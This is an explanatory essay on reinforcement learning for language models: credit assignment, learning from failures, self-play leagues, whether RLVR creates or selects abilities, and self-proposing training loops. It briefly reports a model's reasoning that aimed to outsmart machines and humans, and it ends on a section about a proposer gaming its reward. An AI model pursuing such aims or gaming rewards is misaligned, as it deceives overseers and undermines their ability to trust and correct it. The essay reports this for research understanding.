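In the earlier example of 17 × 24, three of the eight attempts were correct, so the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each token in a correct attempt has an advantage of +1.29, even if it is part of a mistake that cancelled out, and each token in a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.77.

Comparing many attempts gradually separates the useful steps from the rest. Suppose one kind of mistake occurs in one of the three correct answers and four of the five wrong ones. The advantages of those five answers add up to 1.29 − 4 × 0.77, or about −1.8, so the mistake becomes less likely overall. For a harmless phrase that occurs in all eight attempts, the total is zero. The estimate is noisy, and it gets noisier with longer answers because more steps share the same score.

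Michie reinforced late moves more strongly, which works if the decisive mistakes usually come near the end. Another method trains a second network to forecast the reward from each point in the answer. If the forecast drops sharply after a step, that step was probably a mistake. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO, uses such forecasts. AlphaGo Zero avoided much of the problem because its search compared the possible moves separately in every position.

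### Failures fade but do not disappear

MENACE could delete a move by removing its last bead, whereas a softmax policy can only make a strategy less probable. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* points out that the policy's average reward therefore stays below the best strategy's for any finite amount of training.

How quickly a failure fades again depends on the equation. Suppose guessing and long multiplication are the only strategies left, and the model guesses 10 per cent of the time. Under the replicator equation, guessing falls to 1 per cent in about 3.4 units of time and to 0.1 per cent in about 3.3 more. Under the softmax gradient, the first reduction takes about 68 units and the second about 650. A rare failure contributes little to the average loss of reward, so the gradient reduces it slowly. A model that answers millions of questions may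 still produce such failures regularly.

Keeping unsuccessful strategies helps when conditions change. In the game of heads and tails, the learner could recover because it still played tails occasionally. If it had deleted tails during the opponent's run of heads, it would have lost every later round.

### Can a model learn from failures alone?

A success identifies one answer that works, while a failure only rules out one of many possible answers, so it seems natural to expect most of the learning to come from successes. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by training the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from its correct answers, and another only from its wrong ones.

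They measured the results with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also depends on how varied the attempts are. The table shows the percentages for MATH, a general set of problems, and for AIME 2025, a difficult American competition.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
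|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone gave nearly the same accuracy on MATH as the standard methods, and it preserved the variety that training on successes reduced. PPO assigns credit in more detail, but this made little difference on MATH. The AIME figures are less informative because the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7 and 53.3 per cent is two problems.

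Accuracy can rise without any rewarded successes because the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose the model guesses, which it does with probability 0.6, and fails. With a factor of −1, the update changes the logits by −0.4 for guessing, +0.3 for rounding and +0.1 for long multiplication. Each alternative gains in proportion to its current probability. (The formula that Zhu and colleagues use multiplies all three numbers by 0.6, which does not change the proportions.) If the guess succeeds instead, the signs reverse and the model becomes less likely to use either alternative, even though both are better than guessing.

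Training only on successes and training only on failures probably lead to different results because the model trains on small samples of its possible answers. If it could train on every possible answer at once, both methods would change the weights in the same direction, because raising the chance of success lowers the chance of failure by the same amount. Suppose two solutions are always correct and the model produces each with a probability of 50 per cent. Training on successes reinforces whichever solution the model happens to produce, so by chance it may eventually come to use only that one. Training on failures changes nothing, because neither solution ever fails. This fits what Zhu and colleagues observed, since the variety of the model's output fell quickly when it trained only on successes and stayed close to the base model's when it trained only on failures.

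A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a model that can answer with or without a "thinking" mode. With the mode on, it already solved 94.5 per cent of the MATH problems on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with the mode off. Learning from failures alone raised its accuracy to 94.0 per cent, while learning from successes alone did not improve it.

These models were already strong at mathematics, which matters a great deal for the result. Penalizing a wrong answer frees up probability, but most of it goes to alternatives that were already likely. If those are wrong too, training has to penalize them one after another. Zhu and colleagues therefore conclude that learning from failures refines a model's existing knowledge. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses provide a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers,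 and proposes training a separate model to produce plausible mistakes.

### When the opponent changes too

Unlike an answer key, a self-play opponent changes during training, so a strategy's success rate depends on what the opponent currently does. A strategy that training has filtered out may become the best one again.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose a player chooses rock 60 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 10 per cent, and plays against a copy of itself. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average reward is −0.2 for rock, +0.5 for paper and −0.3 for scissors, so training increases the use of paper. Once both copies mostly play paper, scissors has the highest reward, and once they mostly play scissors, rock does. Each new version beats the last, but the player keeps cycling through the same three moves.

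In self-play, a player can improve against its current self while losing the ability to beat earlier versions. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a plain-language account of the program, calls this *forgetting*. An established remedy is *fictitious self-play*, in which the player trains against a mixture of all its past versions. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chose paper would then meet many old versions that play scissors. But *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that this method can waste a lot of time on opponents too weak to teach the player anything.

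Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses difficult opponents more often. If x is the player's chance of beating an opponent, the chance of selecting that opponent is proportional to (1 − x)^p. Suppose the player beats three old versions 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. With p = 1, they make up 7, 36 and 57 per cent of its games, and with p = 2, they make up 1, 28 and 71 per cent. Weighting opponents by x(1 − x) instead favours those of about equal strength, and the shares become 18, 50 and 32 per cent.

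Vinyals and colleagues compared these methods in a simplified version of AlphaStar's training. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for an equal mixture of self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play. But its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged only 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the mixture. An agent can thus have a high rating despite forgetting how to beat some strategies, if the opponents used to measure the rating don't play them.

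For the full program, they built a *league* of players with different tasks:

- **Main agents** trained to beat everyone. They played against themselves and against past players from the whole league, with more games against those that beat them most often.
- **Main exploiters** played only against the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** played against all past players and looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

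The exploiters did not need to be good all-round players. One that won with a single surprise attack was useful because the main agents then had to learn to stop that attack. The designers periodically reset the exploiters to the initial policy, trained on human games, so that they would find new strategies. In the simplified tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

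The league trained for 44 days and stored almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues calculated which mixture of players would be hardest to exploit at each point in training. It consisted mainly of recent players, so the main agents were not just cycling through the same strategies. The final versions ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players on the game's official server.

Later projects use the same approach. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker program against strong players, deliberately flawed players and its own past versions, so that it also learns to exploit weak play. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes prioritised fictitious self-play as a way to keep drones from forgetting how to beat earlier opponents.

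A league can correct only the weaknesses its members find. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its human opponents had little chance to study it and try the same trick repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that its ranking does not directly measure how well it would hold up against opponents who could. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player whom DeepMind quotes in its account, could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

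## Does reinforcement give a language model new abilities or select among those it has?

A model can learn from a reward only if it sometimes earns one. AlphaZero could earn rewards with random moves at first, and it went on to find openings and tactics that nobody had shown it. A language model starts reinforcement after training on trillions of tokens, most of them traceable to human writing. When it later solves harder problems, reinforcement may have built a new ability or made the model use an existing method more often. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using small open models because they can test these before and after reinforcement.

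### How developers run RLVR

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more likely to give answers that a program marks as correct. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual check for mathematics. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and the program compares that answer with the answer key without scoring the reasoning before it.

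Most algorithms also limit how much one batch of answers can change the model. With the settings in that paper, training stops raising a token's probability once it is 28 per cent higher than when the model wrote the answer. A token with a probability of 1 per cent can reach about 1.28 per cent in one batch, and needs roughly sixteen batches to reach 50 per cent even if every batch raises it by the full 28 per cent.

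Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, describe a typical small run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion weights, on 128 mathematics problems per step, with eight attempts at each problem. They kept the version from step 460, by which point the model had made about 470,000 attempts. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 7 to 41 per cent in the first fifty steps and later levelled off at a little over 50 per cent. Meanwhile, the median answer grew from 521 tokens to 3,917, and the share of attempts without a valid final answer fell from 41 to 3 per cent. Some of the early improvement probably came just from finishing with an answer the checker could read.

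### What repeated attempts reveal

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 per cent of its attempts. After reinforcement, it solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and the other never. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems:

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | After reinforcement |
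|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The reinforced model does nine times as well on a single attempt, but much worse with 64 attempts because it can no longer solve one of the two problems.

In practice, researchers sample a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the n would include at least one success. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in four attempts, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50 per cent.

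If reinforcement only selects among methods the model already has, the base model should catch up as k, the number of attempts, grows. If it creates new abilities, the reinforced model should stay ahead on some problems however many attempts both get. Nobody can test the second prediction literally, because with enough attempts even random tokens would produce a correct solution. The dispute is therefore about practical values of k, and the choice of value matters a great deal.

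### The case for selection

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used five base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to the AIME competition. They also tested models on programming and questions about images.

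The reinforced models were better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the mathematics benchmarks, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve, since a model that loses some problems might still gain others. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a reinforced model with 7 billion weights solved 19 at least once. Its base model solved the same 19 and four more. In a block of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the reinforced one did. The base model's success does not seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its working on the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge clearly.

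Longer training made the contrast sharper. The table gives percentages for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, on the competition-level problems used in training and on similar problems that it had not seen:

| Training steps | Seen problems, pass@1 | Seen problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
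| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, accuracy improved mostly on problems the model had already practised, while the range of problems it could solve kept shrinking.

Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the reinforced model's lines of reasoning were all present in the base model. Their evidence is that the base model gives the reinforced model's answers a high average probability per token. I find this less convincing than the counts of solved problems, because they checked only two problems this way and an average can hide an unlikely token. If the base model gives one token in an otherwise ordinary 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.001, the average barely changes, but the whole answer becomes about a thousand times less likely.

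Imitation had a different effect from reinforcement. A Qwen model trained on long worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. A model can evidently learn new methods through next-token prediction, as long as another model or a person already uses them.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which problem-solving methods their models were taught. They invented an arithmetic with eleven numbers, each given a coded name, in which results wrap round after 10. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One can work forwards from the start or undo the operations from the end. They taught one copy of a small Qwen model only the forward method, another only the backward method, and a third both,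 with the method for each problem chosen at random. Each copy then solved about 80 per cent of short problems.

During reinforcement on longer problems, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward-only model at about 50, while the model with both methods reached at least 95 per cent by learning which method suited which problem. None of the models developed a new method. However, the examples had paired methods with problems at random, so the model with both methods learned from reinforcement how to match them, which means that even this clean case of selection added something new to the model.

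### The case for new abilities

The opposing argument, made by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, is that a large improvement on problems with several steps can come from moderate improvements in the individual steps. If a model gets each of five steps right 30 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes all five 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3^5). If reinforcement raises its success rate on each step to 70 per cent, it completes all five 16.8 per cent of the time (0.7^5).

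They tested this in four artificial systems of algebra, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. The models were trained only on single operations and then given problems with two to five. The reinforced model solved, at least one time in eight, 22.6 per cent of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. Its average success rate on that 22.6 per cent was about 60 per cent.

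Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, because they define a capability by what a model can solve within a practical number of attempts. Their own five-step example shows how much depends on that number:

| Attempts | Each step right 30% of the time | Each step right 70% of the time | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 17% | 17 points |
| 128 | 27% | 100% | 73 points |
| 2,000 | 99% | 100% | 1 point |

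A researcher's conclusion about the same change in a model can depend on how many attempts they sample. After 128 attempts, they would probably see no success from the weaker model and conclude that the stronger one had gained an ability. If they continued to 2,000, they would conclude that reinforcement had only made an existing ability more reliable.

This also affects how one should read the best-known experiment on this side. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights 25 functions that change strings of letters. They gave the functions meaningless names, so the model could not guess what they did. One function deletes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in turn changes "balloon" into "balon" and then "nolab". After the model had learned the functions singly, Yuan and colleagues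 trained copies of it in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions that they had kept out of this second stage:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

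With five functions, a model reinforced on combinations led by 4 percentage points at one attempt and by about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues take the widening lead as clear evidence of a new skill. But a lead can also widen for a while, as in the five-step example, when the base model has a small chance of success on each attempt and has not yet had enough attempts to succeed.

The changes in the model's mistakes are better evidence. Before reinforcement on combinations, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the combination, for example by dealing with only one of the functions. Afterwards none did, and the usual failure was a mistake in carrying out one function. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game where the player must reach a target number by combining given numbers. Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17 to 35 per cent without any reinforcement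 on Countdown, but only if the model had already learned basic Countdown skills. Raising the probability of particular answers to string problems could hardly have caused this improvement. The model was applying a general habit of working through a combination part by part. Llama had presumably met this habit in program code, so a defender of selection could still say that reinforcement made it use an old habit in a new place.

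Wang and colleagues got their result by training on single steps, but Yuan and colleagues found that single steps were not enough. The tasks may explain the difference. In Wang and colleagues' algebra, a longer problem mostly repeats one kind of operation, so a model that performs the operation reliably has little else to learn. Yuan and colleagues' model had to work out how differently named functions fitted together, and at first its output usually showed no attempt to do so.

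Other studies mostly agree that models need practice in combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on those skills above 69 per cent, but the models mostly failed on problems that required two skills together. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on the separate skills may not help with the combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary problems, so that the answer to the first became a quantity in the second. Compared with training on the original problems, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58 to 78 per cent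 for one with 30 billion.

The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) describes each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. Models trained with reinforcement solved problems with more numbers than those in their training, and produced trees with new shapes. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some lopsided ones, even at the same depth. Reuse of branches would explain the new shapes, but memorisation of whole solutions would not.

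Another proposal is that most experiments stop too early. Abdulsalam (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged training, as evidence that long reinforcement can uncover behaviours that extensive sampling from the base model does not. But pass@256 fell throughout Yue and colleagues' longer runs, so more steps are evidently not enough by themselves. The difference probably depends on whether the training problems stay hard enough that the model can only just solve them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement improved a method only when the problems were harder than those in the earlier examples.

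### Borrowing a few tokens

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gain from reinforcement they could reproduce by changing the base model's answers in various ways as it wrote them. They used all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Reinforcement had raised accuracy from 10.00 to 19.32 per cent.

The simplest version of the selection theory is that reinforcement makes a model's most probable answers still more likely. *Power sampling* imitates this without training. In the version tested, it draws whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of the base model's probability, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. On MATH-500, a set of easier problems, this raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while reinforcement reached 84.4. On AIME it brought no consistent gain. So if reinforcement selects among answers,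 it selects those that earn a reward, and on hard problems the base model's probabilities are a poor guide to which answers those are.

In the main test, Zhang and colleagues gave both models the same unfinished answer and compared their most probable next tokens. The base model wrote as usual except where these tokens differed, at about 4 per cent of positions, and there the researchers inserted the reinforced model's token.

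| Who writes the answer | Accuracy on AIME | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the two disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Base model, with the reinforced model's token wherever the two disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Reinforced model | 19.32% | 100% |

The margin of error on the 90.5 per cent figure runs from 77 to 109 per cent. Two other pairs of models, tested on MATH-500, gave 89 and 86 per cent.

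The effect of "Alright" looks like a very pure case of selection. The reinforced model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem", whereas the base model often started calculating at once. Zhang and colleagues cite another 2026 study that traces the word to Qwen3's training data, where it apparently introduces careful solutions. The word alone brought out some of that careful behaviour, and it cannot have taught the model any mathematics.

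The later tokens contributed more. They added 5.2 percentage points to the accuracy of answers that already began with "Alright", and were hard to reduce to a rule. The reinforced model writes "Wait" almost six times per answer, against 0.3 times for the base model, but when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write it in the kinds of places where the reinforced model often does, accuracy fell to 4.48 per cent. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

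One of the AIME problems shows how a single token can matter. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. The base model failed in all 16 attempts, and in two of them it answered 118, the sum of the two. In one of the mixed answers, it had also reached 118 and was about to start a new heading when the reinforced model's token, "Wait", replaced the heading. The base model then wrote most of the next passage itself. It checked whether the families overlapped, found that they share (0, 0), and answered 117. The base model could already make this check but had not done so at the right moment.

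The base model's uncertainty was a good predictor of where reinforcement had changed the token probabilities most. Comparing its uncertainty at one heavily changed position and one other position identified the changed one about 95 per cent of the time. Resampling from the base model at such positions brought no improvement, so reinforcement mainly contributed the choice of token.

With more attempts, the borrowed tokens did better than the model they came from:

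| Attempts | Base model | Reinforced model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The first two columns repeat Yue and colleagues' pattern, with the crossing at 256 attempts. The last column suggests that reinforcement had two separable effects, teaching useful decisions and making the answers more alike. In 16 answers to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the reinforced model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. Zhang and colleagues also tried mixing whole answers, with the reinforced model writing each one with a probability of 92 per cent and the base model writing it otherwise. This matched the combination's accuracy on a single attempt but reached only 61.45 per cent at 256 attempts.

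At 256 attempts, the combination's lead is statistically significant over the reinforced model but not over the base model. The comparison also counts attempts rather than computation, and the combination runs both models for every token. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it found solutions that the base model could not find. Their result does show that a reinforced model's pass@k can understate what it learned in training, because the loss of variety hides part of the gain.

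### How far small models can settle the matter

Small models make these experiments possible. Zhang and colleagues collected 512 answers to each of the 120 problems from both the base and the reinforced model, which would be very expensive with a leading model. They also knew exactly what the reinforcement involved. But with only 120 problems the results are still noisy, and the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2 and 10.3 per cent from one run to another.

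A positive result from a small model carries over to larger models better than a negative one does. If an 8-billion-weight model can learn to combine functions through reinforcement, the claim that reinforcement can never teach this is false. A 7-billion-weight model's failure to find anything new in 450 steps is much weaker evidence about a far larger model trained for longer on far more varied tasks. Scale might strengthen either side's case, because a larger base model has more methods to select from and also completes more of the long chains that reinforcement could build on. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of their time, and name continued scaling, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as possible ways past the limit.

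### The mathematics of 2026

The leading models have solved problems whose solutions could not have been in their training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, wrote in *About FrontierMath* that as of July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. Its example is the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

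Around the start of August, OpenAI published results on ten open problems from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. Willison (2026) quotes the company's description of them as problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post on his blog thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, though Willison understood this as the cost per problem. Willison also points out that the company didn't say how many problems the model had failed on, so nobody can work out a success rate.

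More is known about how many problems the model attempted for the next release. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The success rate was therefore about 9 per cent, a measure much closer to pass@1 than to pass@256. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts included proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics.

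In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early December, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The post also tests whether the models work mainly by generating candidates and discarding the failures. A system that did so should be unusually good at finding counterexamples, because they are often easy to check once found. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Most of the AI results therefore needed another kind of argument, typically one with many steps that have to fit together.

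These results show what the finished systems can do, but not how much of that ability came from prediction and how much from reinforcement. OpenAI says both contributed to GPT-6 Astra. To measure the contribution of reinforcement, researchers would have to give Astra's base model the same problems, with enough attempts to compare it with the finished model.

### Old to the model, new to mathematics

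If Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds for the largest models, reinforcement only selects from what the base model could already produce. The proofs could still be new, because a base model can assign some probability to a proof that no mathematician has written down.

A language model gives some probability to every possible sequence of tokens, so a base model could in principle produce any proof short enough for it to write. Suppose a proof depends on fifty decisive choices, and the base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It would produce the whole proof once in 10^50 attempts, which in practice means never. If reinforcement raises the rate for each choice to 90 per cent, the model produces the proof about once in 190 attempts. The base model could already produce each step, and many mathematicians probably knew each one too, but neither had put the steps together.

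Selection can produce something new in this way as long as the verifier does not need the answer in advance. Most of the experiments above used answer keys, which limit training to problems that someone has already solved. Other verifiers can check a solution without an answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668 × 668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but there are 2^446,224 ways to fill in the grid. A proof checker also works without an answer key, because it tests each step of the proof it is given.

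It is also hard to establish whether a result is new to mathematics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from open to solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some of these had been solved years earlier and were reclassified only because somebody had found or confirmed the old solution. A model that produces a solution to such a problem may have worked it out itself or taken it from a paper that specialists had missed.

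## Can language models teach themselves as game programs did?

A proof checker can verify a proof without an answer key, but somebody still has to choose the theorem. AlphaGo Zero didn't need anyone to choose its problems, because each game against itself produced new positions to solve. Go's exact rules make every position reached in play a valid problem and determine who won. The opponent is also always equally strong, which keeps the results informative. The result of a game that either side is equally likely to win carries 1 bit of information, compared with about 0.29 bits when the favourite has a 95 per cent chance of winning.

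Most of the tasks that people give to language models lack some or all of this:

| | Go | Python puzzles | Formal proofs | Job application letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a task valid | The rules | The program runs and always gives the same output | The statement is well formed | Someone's judgement |
| What determines success | The rules | Running the program | A proof checker | An employer's decision, weeks later |
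| What keeps the difficulty right | An equal opponent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Researchers have tried to fill the gaps in the last row by having the model write tasks as a *proposer* and attempt them as a *solver*. It learns from the results in both roles.

### A model that writes its own exercises

The best-known loop of this kind comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*. One language model plays both roles under different instructions, and Python is the verifier. Every task consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second number. With the input [4, 9, 2], the output is 4. A round of training has five steps:

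1. The proposer reads a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. It then writes a program and an input, but not the output.
2. Python runs the program twice. If it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs, the task is invalid. Otherwise Python's output completes the task.
3. The solver receives the task with one part missing. In *deduction*, it predicts the output. In *abduction*, it looks for an input that produces the output 4, and any such input counts, for example [1, 4]. In *induction*, it writes the program itself from a short description and some examples, and Python tests the result on further examples.
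4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is 1 − s, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights using both rewards.

If the solver attempts a task eight times, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875 when one attempt is correct and 0.5 when four are. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for the hardest tasks that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

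The researchers supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those of Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best of the rival models they list that trained on problems chosen by people.

| Model | Human-chosen problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
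| The same, after Open-Reasoner-Zero's training | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Both versions improved by more than 10 percentage points in mathematics after practising only on Python puzzles. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat Open-Reasoner-Zero by 1.8 points on average. But their model started from a version of Qwen specialised in code. From the same starting model, training on human-chosen problems gave better results, also by 1.8 points.

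"Zero data" describes only the reinforcement stage, because the model had already learned from an enormous amount of text. The gains depended heavily on that start. They averaged 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion, but only 3.2 for a weaker Llama model with 8 billion. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver without rewarding the proposer, the average for Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.4 per cent, so about four fifths of the improvement didn't depend on teaching the model to pose better problems.

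The verifier also checks only answers, not the reasoning that leads to them. One piece of the Llama model's reasoning included the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such loops still need oversight.

### Board games, card games and proofs

Having language models play actual games copies AlphaZero's method more closely. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models against themselves on noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game. All three features of Go are present here, but the purpose was to improve general reasoning rather than skill at the games. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, while imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model raised it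 only to 39.7 per cent.

These games are too small to contain much mathematics. The *SPIRAL* team found examples of general habits that carried over, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. This looks more like drawing out existing abilities than like AlphaZero's discovery of chess openings. Some of the gain may also come from giving a valid final answer more often. In the RLVR run that Zhang, Lu and colleagues described, which used the same base model, the share of attempts without a valid final answer fell from 41 to 3 per cent.

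Formal mathematics can be checked as strictly as a game of Go, and it contains far more to learn. In the programming language Lean, theorems are stated precisely, and a small program checks every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by searching for proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as inspired by AlphaZero. According to Nature Asia, AlphaProof, together with a geometry program, solved four of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a score equivalent to a silver medal.

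AlphaProof's curriculum started with existing problems. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about 1 million of them into Lean, giving some 80 million statements. A mistranslation does less harm than a wrong answer key would, because a proof of the mistranslated statement is still a correct proof. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof also generated variants and trained on those before trying the original again. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two later Lean provers that went further, solving all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

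### When the proposer games its reward

Self-play loops for language models usually improve quickly and then level off. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) investigated why by running one for much longer than earlier studies had. They started with a prover with 7 billion weights and tried to solve as many as possible of 3,323 Lean problems.

In each round, the solver attempts every problem eight times. For each problem still unsolved, a proposer writes an easier, related one. A third copy of the model, the *guide*, scores the new problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by a difficulty reward much like Zhao and colleagues', except that the easiest 30 per cent of problems earn nothing.

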